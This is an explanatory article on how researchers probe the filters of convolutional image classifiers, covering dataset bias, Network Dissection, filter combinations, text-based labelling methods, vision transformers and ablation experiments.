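# What the filters of convolutional networks reveal about learned bias and hierarchies of knowledge

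## What a filter computes and what it means to probe one

A convolutional neural network is an artificial neural network used mainly to recognise images. It takes a picture as a grid of numbers, passes the grid through a series of layers and outputs a score for each label it has learned, such as "dog" or "keyboard". Most of the layers consist of filters, small blocks of numbers called weights that slide across the layer below and respond strongly to some patterns and weakly to others. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over many labelled photographs, until the scores fit the labels.

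The engineers who build such a network therefore do not know in advance what its filters will respond to, and since the early 2010s much research has tried to find out after training. Researchers want to know which concepts the filters respond to, where a concept is anything people can name and label in a picture, whether a colour, texture, part, object or scene. They also want to know whether the weights encode incidental features of the training photographs. The usual account of these networks is that early layers detect edges, middle layers detect parts and late layers detect objects. It is an open question how far this account explains why a network gives a picture the label it does.

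### The arithmetic of one filter

Take a strip of a greyscale image, three pixels high and nine wide, in which 9 stands for bright and 1 for dark. It shows a dark stripe on a bright ground:

```
9  9  9  1  1  1  9  9  9
9  9  9  1  1  1  9  9  9
9  9  9  1  1  1  9  9  9
```

A simple filter for vertical edges has positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right:

```
1  0  -1
1  0  -1
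1  0  -1
```

Lay the filter over the leftmost three columns, multiply each pixel by the weight on top of it and add up the nine products. All the pixels there are 9, so the left column contributes 27, the right column takes 27 away, and the response is 0. One step further along, the right column of the filter lies on dark pixels, and the sum is 27 − 3 = 24. Sliding on to the end of the strip gives seven responses:

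```
0  24  24  0  -24  -24  0
```

This sliding, multiplying and adding is called convolution, which gives the network its name. The grid of responses that one filter produces over a whole image is its feature map. The map is positive where the image darkens from left to right, negative where it brightens, and zero where it does neither. A horizontal edge gives zero because it affects the left and right columns alike.

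The layer then adds a constant, called the bias term (unrelated to biased data), to every response and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. With a bias term of zero, the strip becomes 0, 24, 24, 0, 0, 0, 0. The filter now marks only the left edge of the stripe, and the network would need a second filter, with the signs reversed, to mark the right one. With a bias term of −5, the filter's output would also be zero at faint edges, because a contrast of one grey level gives a response of 3, which the bias term lowers to −2 and ReLU replaces with zero.

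*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that training can find such weights. It starts a two-pixel filter from random values, supplies the edge map that the weights (1, −1) would produce, and after ten rounds of correction reaches about (1.04, −0.93). The training data for real networks supply only the final label, not the map that each filter should produce, so a filter may not learn a pattern that people have a name for.

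Filters beyond the first layer work in the same way, except that their input is the stack of feature maps below them. A 3 by 3 filter that sits on 512 maps has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights, and it can combine maps. A filter that adds the response for a left edge to the response for a right edge a few pixels away, for example, would respond to stripes. (Many papers call a feature map a channel, and a filter together with its map a unit.)

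Stacking layers also enlarges the receptive field, which is the region of the input image that can affect a response. With 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), a first-layer response depends on 3 by 3 pixels. A second-layer response depends on 3 by 3 first-layer responses, whose windows overlap and together cover 5 by 5 pixels. A third layer extends this to 7 by 7, and each further layer adds two pixels to the width.

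Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built the VGG networks on this fact. If every layer has C maps, three 3 by 3 layers need 27C² weights, while a single 7 by 7 layer with the same receptive field needs 49C². The stack also applies the ReLU three times instead of once, which lets it compute more complicated functions. Between blocks of layers, the networks keep only the largest response in each 2 by 2 square, which halves the width and height of the maps and makes every later step span twice as many pixels. In the 16-layer version, a response in the last convolutional layer depends on a region 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image.

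A filter's receptive field is an upper limit on the region of the image that can affect its output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, so only a fraction of that region matters in practice. A wide receptive field allows a filter to respond to whole objects or their backgrounds, but it isn't evidence that any filter does.

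### Where the layered picture comes from

The idea of a hierarchy is older than convolutional networks. In the 1950s and 1960s, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple responded to an edge at a particular orientation and position, while cells they called complex tolerated shifts in position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the brain recognises patterns through a cascade of the two. Kunihiko Fukushima turned this proposal into a computer model, the neocognitron, in 1979. Its layers alternate between cells that extract local features and cells that tolerate small shifts, and the later layers gradually combine the local features.

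Modern training methods for convolutional networks arrived in the late 1980s. The breakthrough came in 2012, when a network now known as AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a collection with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, but nobody could say much about how it worked. Its first-layer filters apply directly to the pixels, so one can print them as small pictures. Later filters apply to other feature maps, so looking at their weights reveals little.

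Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a way around this for a network much like AlexNet. They picked one strong response in a feature map, set all other responses in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, down to the pixels. The result resembles a fragment of the original photograph containing only the structures that drove the response. They did this for a random selection of feature maps in each layer, using each map's nine strongest responses across ImageNet's validation images.

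Zeiler and Fergus found that the maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 maps responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 maps responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 maps to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. Early maps settled within a few passes through the training data, while late ones took 40 to 50.

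These pictures did more than anything else to establish the account of edges, parts and objects, and they support part of it, because strong responses in later layers go with more complex content. But they show only a filter's nine strongest responses across 50,000 images, and the images that produce weaker responses might look quite different. The pictures also don't show that the network computes its dog faces from the textures one layer down. Establishing a hierarchy of knowledge in the full sense, with complex concepts built out of simpler ones, requires evidence about the connections between filters as well as about the filters.

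One map in layer 5 responded to the grass behind objects. The nine image patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common until the projections showed this. If nearly all the photographs of sheep in a training set include grass, for example, then grass is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means.

### Dataset bias and the game of naming the dataset

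Many spurious cues come from dataset bias, a regularity in the collected images that does not hold in the world. Torralba and Efros (2011) demonstrated the problem in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game they called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 photographs from each of twelve well-known collections to tell which collection a new photograph came from. The classifier, which used hand-designed image measurements, was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

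Some of this is unsurprising, since some collections had more street scenes and others more single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cut-out cars from five collections, and the classifier still scored 61%, against a chance level of 20%. One collection had more cars seen from the side, and ImageNet had more racing cars. Such differences made car classifiers work much less well on other collections. Their average precision (a score that combines missed cars and false alarms) was 53.4% on images from their own collection and 27.5% on images from the others.

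Torralba and Efros traced the differences to how dataset makers select pictures, how photographers frame things, how annotators apply labels, and which images stand in for "everything else". They also acknowledged that measuring a collection against the world would require an unbiased sample of the world, which nobody has. The game therefore measures only how far collections differ from one another, and it can't detect a bias that all of them share.

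Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern networks and three collections of web images meant to be broad: YFCC, CC and DataComp. After training on a million images from each, a recent convolutional network correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, where chance is 33.3%. AlexNet reached 77.8%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three. A network could memorise which part each training image belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new images, so the original result must rest on real differences between the collections. They also distinguish dataset bias from social bias. A collection of indoor furniture images is mostly free of gender or racial stereotypes but is still a very poor sample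 of the world.

Researchers still dispute what those differences are. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed information from the images before playing the game. Their network scored 82.0% on the full images, 73.2% on object outlines alone and 69.8% on maps that showed only which kind of thing was where. A language model given only a one-sentence machine-written caption for each image scored 63.8%. On this evidence, the collections differ a good deal in what they depict.

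In the latest repetition, *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) obtained 84% to 87% accuracy with three current networks, but argued that much of this accuracy comes from image size. The collections store their pictures at different resolutions, and resizing them all to one format leaves faint traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou fed the trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-made textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. They also shrank each image, enlarged it again and took the difference from the original, to isolate what resizing destroys. Networks trained on these differences alone reached 88% to 89%, better than on the images themselves. When they grouped the images by content, using features from a network called DINOv2 and no dataset labels, the groups matched the collections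 only 47% of the time.

The textures are convincing evidence that resolution can reveal which dataset an image came from. The other two results seem weaker. Resizing removes fine detail, but much of that detail lies along the outlines of whatever the photograph shows, so it still carries some content. Grouping without labels picks up only differences large enough to dominate the comparison. Image size is also unlikely to explain the result with captions. The datasets probably differ in both resolution and content, and a network that has to name the dataset will use whichever difference is easier to detect.

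The traces of resizing are the more awkward finding for anyone who studies filters, because no human viewer would think to look for them. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a similar case, in which classifiers beat chance on several object-recognition datasets using only small image fragments with no recognisable content.

### Four ways of probing

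The game shows what a network can learn from a collection of images, but researchers have to examine a particular network's internals to find out what that network learned. They have four main ways to do this.

The oldest idea for probing a filter is to run many photographs through the trained network and look at the ones that activate the filter most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus did this by eye, and Network Dissection, a later method, does it systematically with labelled images.

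Feature visualization adjusts the pixels of a synthetic image, step by step, until the chosen filter responds as strongly as possible. Zeiler and Fergus credit the idea to Erhan and colleagues (2009). They object that the result depends on a careful choice of starting image and does not show how much a pattern can vary before the filter's response weakens.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the responses of one layer of a frozen network to test whether a concept can be predicted from those responses. Liu and He trained one on a network that had learned without dataset labels, and it identified which dataset an image came from with 76.2% accuracy.

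Ablation means switching off a filter, or a larger part of the network, and measuring how the output changes. Of the four methods, only ablation intervenes in the network's own computation, while the others record or provoke responses. Researchers dispute how far to trust probes and synthetic images.

### Present, used, explanatory

Much of the disagreement over such results comes from confusing three claims. The first is that a concept is present in the network, meaning that some filter or layer responds to it reliably. The second is that the network uses the concept, meaning that its output depends on that response. The third and most ambitious is that the concept explains why a particular picture received its label.

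In one of Zeiler and Fergus's experiments, a filter detected a feature that the network appeared not to use to classify the image. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and, at each position, recorded the activity of the layer-5 map with the strongest response and the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The map responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability was most sensitive to covering the wheel. Someone who looked only at the map would have wrongly concluded that the network recognised the car by its lettering. The test is rough because it covers pixels instead of switching off the filter, and the lettering may still have contributed a little.

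A filter can respond strongly yet have little effect on later layers, because each later filter multiplies the maps below it by its own weights, and those weights may be close to zero.

Showing that a network uses a feature is not enough to explain its output. In another of their photographs, a pomeranian with a ball, the strongest map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face lowered both the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian", and when the ball was still in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball". The map clearly responds to the face, and the network is at least likely to use that response. But the response does not explain why the network chose "pomeranian" over the many other breeds that also have faces, and the label depends on a great many other maps as well. An adequate explanation would have to predict what the network will do with new photographs,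 including ones where the face is present and the label is wrong.

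## Naming the filters of AlexNet with Network Dissection

Naming filters by eye, as Zeiler and Fergus did, takes time and depends on the viewer's judgement. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) named them by measurement instead. They took images on which people had already marked many concepts, recorded where a filter responded most strongly, and named the filter after the concept whose marked areas best overlapped those places. The procedure requires no further training, so they could apply it to every filter of a network and compare networks by how many concepts they found.

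### Scoring a filter against 1,197 concepts

The image set, Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), merges five existing collections. It has more than 60,000 images, labeled with 1,197 concepts of six kinds.

| Kind of concept | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
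| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

(The rows add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one kind.) Object, part and material labels mark individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

To score a filter k, the method collects its responses at every position in every image and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels where the response reaches the threshold. Call the marked region M(x) for an image x, and call the region that carries the label of concept c L(x). The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

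```
IoU(k, c) = sum of |M(x) ∩ L(x)|  /  sum of |M(x) ∪ L(x)|
```

The sums run over all images that have labels of the same kind as c. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the filter takes the name of the one with the highest score. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that at least one of its filters detects.

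Suppose a filter fires on 200 pixels in the whole image set, a concept covers 1,000 pixels, and the two share 60. Their union is 200 + 1,000 − 60 = 1,140 pixels, so the score is 60/1,140, or 0.053. The filter passes, although 70% of the pixels it fires on lie outside the concept and it misses 94% of the concept's area. An overlap of 47 pixels would have been enough to pass.

The cut-off has to be low because a filter that fires on so few pixels can't cover a large concept. If a concept covers 3,800 pixels and all 200 of the filter's pixels fall inside it, the score is again 0.053. A filter can therefore get this score whether it fires mostly outside the concept or only inside it. A colour that covers more than about an eighth of all pixels can't pass, since even if all the filter's pixels fell on that colour, the score would be below 0.005/0.125 = 0.04.

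Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which makes comparisons between networks more trustworthy than the name of any one filter. The 0.5% threshold matters more. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied it in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, and found that looser thresholds shifted the names towards colours and textures. A filter that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses were both named "brown". Zhou and colleagues therefore favour a tight threshold, which brings out what is specific to each filter. But this also means that the name "horse" describes only the filter's strongest responses, and that "brown" fits better over a wider range.

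### Colours first, objects later, few parts

The main test case was an AlexNet that had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts, from the 2.4 million photographs of a collection called Places. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Human raters first decided which filters had a describable meaning at all, and Zhou and colleagues sorted those filters by kind of concept:

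| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable filters | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Method's label judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
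| Human label judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

Colours and textures make up all but two of the interpretable filters in conv1, and objects make up 59% in conv5. This supports the general trend from simple to complex, but gives much weaker support to the sequence of edges, parts and objects. Broden has no label for edges, so the method can't confirm that early filters detect them. The counts also show no middle stage made of parts. Parts make up at most 9% of the interpretable filters in any layer, and in conv3, where one would expect them to dominate, objects outnumber them eight to one. Some of this imbalance may come from the vocabulary, which has more than twice as many objects as parts. A filter that responds to the front of a car could also easily be labelled a car detector.

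The last two rows of the table come from a check on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Raters saw 15 images with a filter's strongest regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same filters earlier, and the raters didn't know which were which. The percentages cover only interpretable filters. At conv5, 71% of 194 is about 138 filters, a little over half of the layer. At conv1, 37% of 57 is about 21 of the layer's 96 filters.

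The method did worst where its vocabulary was most limited. Bau and colleagues say the figure at conv1 is low because Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the filters there. Even at conv5, raters accepted only 39% of the labels for texture filters, against 75% for object filters. Some disagreements between people and the method concern the level of description. People described one conv4 filter as "horizontal lines", while the method labelled it "crosswalk". They described another as "windows", while the method labelled it "chequered". Either description could fit the images used to label the filter, but the two lead to different predictions about new images.

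### How the training data change the labels

The same architecture trained on ImageNet, whose labels are mostly single objects, produced fewer unique detectors than the version trained on scenes. Deeper architectures also produced more unique detectors when trained on Places than on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that recognising a scene requires recognising several objects in it, so a network trained on scenes benefits from more object detectors. This seems plausible, but the label set may also favour scene networks. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that Broden's labels suit networks trained on Places better and lack many of the animal species that late ImageNet filters respond to. An ImageNet filter for one breed of dog may score poorly against "dog" because it doesn't respond to most dogs.

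A transfer experiment avoids much of this problem because it follows the same filters from one training set to another. Zhou and colleagues took the AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places. Of the 256 filters in conv5, 139 kept their concept. Among the rest, a filter for white dogs came to respond to waterfalls, and two other dog filters became a horse filter and a cow filter, probably because these animals appear in scenes such as pastures. Most of the filters that changed kept some visual resemblance to their old concept: 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour. When a network trained on Places was then trained on ImageNet, several filters became dog detectors. The concepts a layer detects therefore depend heavily on what its training images show.

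The training task also affects which detectors a network learns. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising since it never received colour as input. Most networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

Zhou and colleagues found that object detectors in conv5 did not start out as texture detectors or otherwise shift between kinds of concept during training. But one filter switched from detecting roads to detecting cars, and another from roads to aeroplanes. Cars and aeroplanes often stand on tarmac, so the earlier responses may have been to the background.

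### Mixing the filters

A single filter may not be the right thing to name. A layer's responses at one position form a list of 256 numbers, and any weighted sum of them is as easy to compute as the numbers themselves. Szegedy and colleagues argued in 2013 that random weighted sums were just as interpretable as single filters. If so, a filter that matches "lamp" would not be special.

Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the space of responses. For example, suppose filter A gives 10 for dogs and 0 for cars, and filter B does the opposite. Rotating by 45 degrees replaces them with the mixtures (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2, which give 7.1 and −7.1 for a dog, and 7.1 and 7.1 for a car. The first mixture no longer distinguishes dogs from cars, but no information is lost, because rotating back recovers A and B exactly. With 256 filters, each mixture combines all of them.

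The rotated version of conv5 had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer could still support the same classifications, since later layers can undo the rotation. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that training finds such a solution by freezing the convolutional layers of a similar network and retraining the layers above them. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original responses and 51.7% with rotated ones.

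The result is good evidence against the view that all directions are equally meaningful. It also helps explain why they had seemed so, since looking only at the strongest images hid the difference. For some concepts, such as "head", the strongest images for a random mixture of filters looked perfectly consistent, but the mixture overlapped less with the concept across the whole image set than the best single filter did.

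But random mixtures are a weak comparison, because blending 256 filters at once would disrupt any arrangement in which one filter or a handful represents a concept. The test therefore can't show that single filters are the best units to examine. It also doesn't show that the network needs nameable filters, and the retraining result suggests that it doesn't. Batch normalisation, a common training aid that rescales the responses in each layer, supports this. It substantially reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

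### Concepts that need several filters

In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi compared single filters with combinations of filters fitted to a concept. They kept Broden and the 0.5% threshold, but for each concept they learned a weight for every filter in a layer, so that the weighted sum of the thresholded maps would mark the right pixels. These weights define a concept direction, a combination of filters that represents one concept. They then compared each combination with the best single filter for the concept, using images that had not been used to fit either.

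In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 92% of concepts at conv1 and 76% at conv5. When the task was only to say whether the concept appeared in the image, the figure at conv5 was 88%. Some of this advantage is inevitable, because a combination can always put all its weight on one filter and does worse only if it overfits its training images. Most of the failures did involve concepts with very few examples or very small objects. The size of the gain is better evidence, since combinations scored up to four times as high as the best filter for some colours.

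The number of filters needed depended on the kind of concept and the task. Performance at marking a concept's pixels peaked at about 8 conv5 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Performance at deciding whether a concept was present levelled off by about 50 filters for most kinds of concept.

Some filters were also useful for several concepts. One conv5 filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and helped to recognise all three. A single label from Broden would misdescribe it, although "torso of a farm animal" would fit quite well. About 15% of the filters in conv1 were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts. Much of this overlap was unavoidable because there were more than ten concepts for every filter in that layer.

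Bau and colleagues found few object detectors in networks trained without human labels. Fong and Vedaldi later found that combining filters improved results five- or sixfold for such networks, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained with labels. At least some of the missing concepts were apparently present but spread over more filters. The number of single-filter detectors therefore depends on how a network arranges its concepts as much as on how many it has.

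Single-filter scores are still informative. For 82% of concepts, the scores of individual conv5 filters correlated significantly with their weights in the combination. The weights also have some structure. Subtracting the weights for "green" from those for "grass" and adding those for "blue" gives a direction whose nearest concept is "sky". However, Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights to Broden's labels, so a good fit shows that a concept is present in the layer but not whether the network uses it.

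Fong and Vedaldi also objected to relying on the strongest responses. Network Dissection adds up overlaps over the whole image set, so a few excellent matches can outweigh many failures. When they scored images one at a time, the best filter for "dog" or "train" scored zero on many images containing that object, often because no response reached the threshold. They proposed showing examples from every tenth of the range of scores. For "dog" and "aeroplane", the learned combinations of filters marked sensible regions even in most of the lower-scoring examples, while the single filters did so only in examples near the top of the range.

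### Labels without a fixed list

A filter can match only concepts that Broden contains. Zhou and colleagues note that a filter might detect the corner of a room, which has no entry, or the leg of a wooden stool, which is too specific to score well against "chair". Most newer methods therefore replace the marked images with models that connect pictures to text. The best known, CLIP, learned from captioned images to give a picture and a fitting description similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP to choose labels from any list of words, without anyone having to outline objects.

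Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use such embeddings to make a whole network searchable. For each filter, they take the images that activate it most, crop them to the relevant region, embed the crops and average the results. About 30 images are enough for a stable average on ImageNet. A user can then type in a concept and find the filters closest to it, compare the filters of two networks, or list the filters that match none of the expected concepts. Unlike Network Dissection, SemanticLens also estimates how much each filter contributed to a particular prediction. It does this by tracing the output back through the network, not by changing the filter and observing the result.

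The average embedding reflects everything that the strongest images have in common, including things the filter ignores. A filter for cartons may come out as "cat", because cats in photographs often sit in cartons. To correct this, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, pair each strong image with a very similar one that activates the filter less than average. If p and q are the embeddings of the two images, both scaled to length 1, they replace p with

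```
p − γ (p · q) q
```

Here p · q measures how similar the two images are, and γ sets how much of the shared content to remove, from none at 0 to all at 1. If the second image shows a cat without a carton, the subtraction weakens "cat" and leaves "carton". The label of one filter in ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, changed from "resort area" to "thatch palm".

To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues used an image generator to draw each one, then measured the filter's average response to them as a percentage of its maximum response to real images. For ResNet-50, the result was 28% for SemanticLens labels, 31% for CLIP-Dissect labels and 34% for the contrastive labels. It rose to 41% when a vision-language model, which describes images in words, also proposed labels after seeing both sets of images.

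The subtraction can remove too much. For one feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits a layer's responses into more separate features), the similar images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what the images shared changed the label from "elephant" to "elephant tree", which is a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 restored the label "elephant". The stronger setting also did badly on close-up photographs of skin, where the paired images were nearly identical.

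*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for a filter's label. The model starts with ten ImageNet classes, including the five that best match the filter, and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of the concept, and the filter's average response to them is the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. For one filter, the search started with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the chosen labels were not in the starting vocabulary of 1,000 classes, which gives some idea of how much a fixed list can miss.

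The procedure is itself biased toward whatever produces the strongest response. If a filter is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, the search may find only one of them.

### Testing a label on new images

A name based on the images that activate a filter most strongly is a guess about what will activate it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests that guess by generating images of the proposed concept and counting how many activate the filter above the level that only 1% of ordinary images reach. One filter in an 18-layer network had two candidate labels, both based on the images that activated it most strongly. Of the images generated for "curly dense coat", 98% exceeded that level, compared with 26% for "small round beards".

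In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, images generated from Network Dissection's labels strongly activated the corresponding filters 45% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for CLIP-Dissect's labels. Ji and colleagues' own labels reached 86%, but the comparison favors their method because they first drop filters without a clear preference and then discard labels that do poorly on the same test. Without the second step, the figure was 73%. The 45% may be the more useful result, because it means that Network Dissection's labels failed this test more than half the time. Some of the failures could be due to the generator, whose pictures differ from photographs.

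Generated images test whether the concept activates the filter, but not what else activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most human checks don't test whether the concept reliably activates the filter, because raters see only the images with the strongest activations and judge whether the label fits them. Raters would accept the label "animal" for a filter that responds only to Dalmatians, even though nearly all animals leave it inactive. The IoU score is less prone to this error because it falls when a filter misses parts of a concept, but the raters who checked Network Dissection's labels had no way to notice such misses.

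Oikarinen and colleagues instead correlate a filter's response with the presence of the concept across all the images of a test set, whether the response is strong or weak. They estimated presence with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. In the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's, and 0.24 for those of a method called Linear Explanations. Linear Explanations probably scored highest because it fits its labels to the full range of responses.

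They repeated the test with human raters for the five best methods, which did not include Network Dissection. Asking people about every image would have cost about $108,000, so they chose the most informative images and combined the answers statistically, which reduced the cost to $720. Linear Explanations again performed best. Two methods built on large language models did no better than CLIP-Dissect, partly because their labels were too specific to describe weaker responses.

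Even the best correlation, 0.24, is low, because it means that the label accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the filter's response. Describing each filter as a weighted sum of four or five concepts raised the correlation to at least 0.29 but made the label longer and harder to read. Noise in the estimates must lower all these correlations somewhat, but they still suggest that one short name leaves out most of what a typical late filter does.

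The choice of test also affects which method looks best. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that in ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a filter responds more strongly to a generated image of its LINE label than to a random other image 97% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for three earlier methods. LINE also had the highest correlation between labels and responses across real images, but it was only 0.08, so labels that do very well on the first test can still predict little about how a filter responds to ordinary photographs. On two networks trained on Places, an older method had a higher correlation than LINE.

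### The same order in vision transformers

The trend from colours to objects could simply follow from the architecture, since an early filter in a convolutional network covers too small a region to contain most objects. Vision transformers offer a way to test this because their design doesn't prevent them from detecting whole objects early on. They cut an image into patches and can combine information from all of them, starting in the first layer.

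Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used CLIP-Dissect to label the units of ResNet-50 and four vision transformers. The transformers had the same architecture, with twelve blocks of 768 units each, but were trained differently. In all four transformers, colours were the largest category in the first block and had almost vanished by the last. In the first block of one network, 19 units were labelled "green". Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different concepts also grew, from fewer than 100 in early blocks to about twice as many in late ones.

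ResNet-50 followed the same order, but its middle layers had more units for textures, while those of the transformers had more for objects and natural things. Training also made some difference. In a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, nearly half of the labelled units in the middle layers matched textures and materials.

A small receptive field therefore can't be the whole reason for the order. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several layers of computation in any architecture. Their evidence has the usual weakness of relying on labels based on the images that activate each unit most strongly, and it covers only the units whose labels fitted better than average, about 40% of each block. Chatbots also first sorted the labels into categories, which the researchers then corrected by hand. These limitations seem unlikely to produce such a steady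 trend in four differently trained networks.

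## Switching off single filters to see whether they matter

A filter's label describes what activates it but doesn't show whether the network uses the response. To test that by ablation, researchers usually set the filter's feature map to zero and measure how much accuracy falls. In 2018, two groups ran this test on image classifiers and reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether filters with a clear meaning are worth studying.

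### Selective filters and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used a measure of meaning that needs no concept labels. They averaged a filter's response over its feature map and then over all the images of each class, and calculated

```
class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)
```

Here μ_max is the filter's mean response to the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean response to all the other classes. A filter that averages 8 for bedrooms and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. Selectivity is 0 if the filter responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

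A filter can match a concept perfectly and still have low class selectivity. Suppose six of ten classes are animals, and a filter gives 8 for every animal and 0 for everything else. Five of the nine classes averaged in μ_rest are then also animals, so μ_rest is 4.4 and the index is only 0.29. The difference matters less when there are many classes. With 200 classes, a filter that responds equally to ten of them and to nothing else still scores 0.91.

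Morcos and colleagues found no sign that removing selective filters does more damage than removing others. In a small non-convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective filters tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, selective filters were again no more important than others.

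Networks trained with batch normalisation provided further evidence, since they had less selective filters and coped better with losing filters. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective filters might harm a network, and that studying such filters, or the images that activate them most, could mislead researchers. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result might not apply to a filter for wheels or snow.

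### The bed filter

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but also recorded the accuracy for each class. One conv5 filter in their AlexNet, which was trained on 365 kinds of scene, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom".

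The two results are consistent because overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365 = 0.06 points, and a loss of 15 points lowers it by 0.04. Together, these two classes account for about half of the overall loss of 0.2 points.

Many other filters behaved like the bed filter. Removing any single filter from the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the filters in conv5, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for "waterfall", after they removed a filter that responded to waterfalls. When they removed the filters that mattered most to a class, one after another, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average after five filters and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random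 filters had almost no effect.

Each class had only 200 test images, so the largest of 365 losses will be at least a few points by chance. But chance can't easily produce losses of 20 or 50 points, and a control experiment is further evidence against that explanation. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's responses, as in Network Dissection's rotation test, and removed one random mixture of filters at a time. The largest class losses were smaller than those from removing individual filters.

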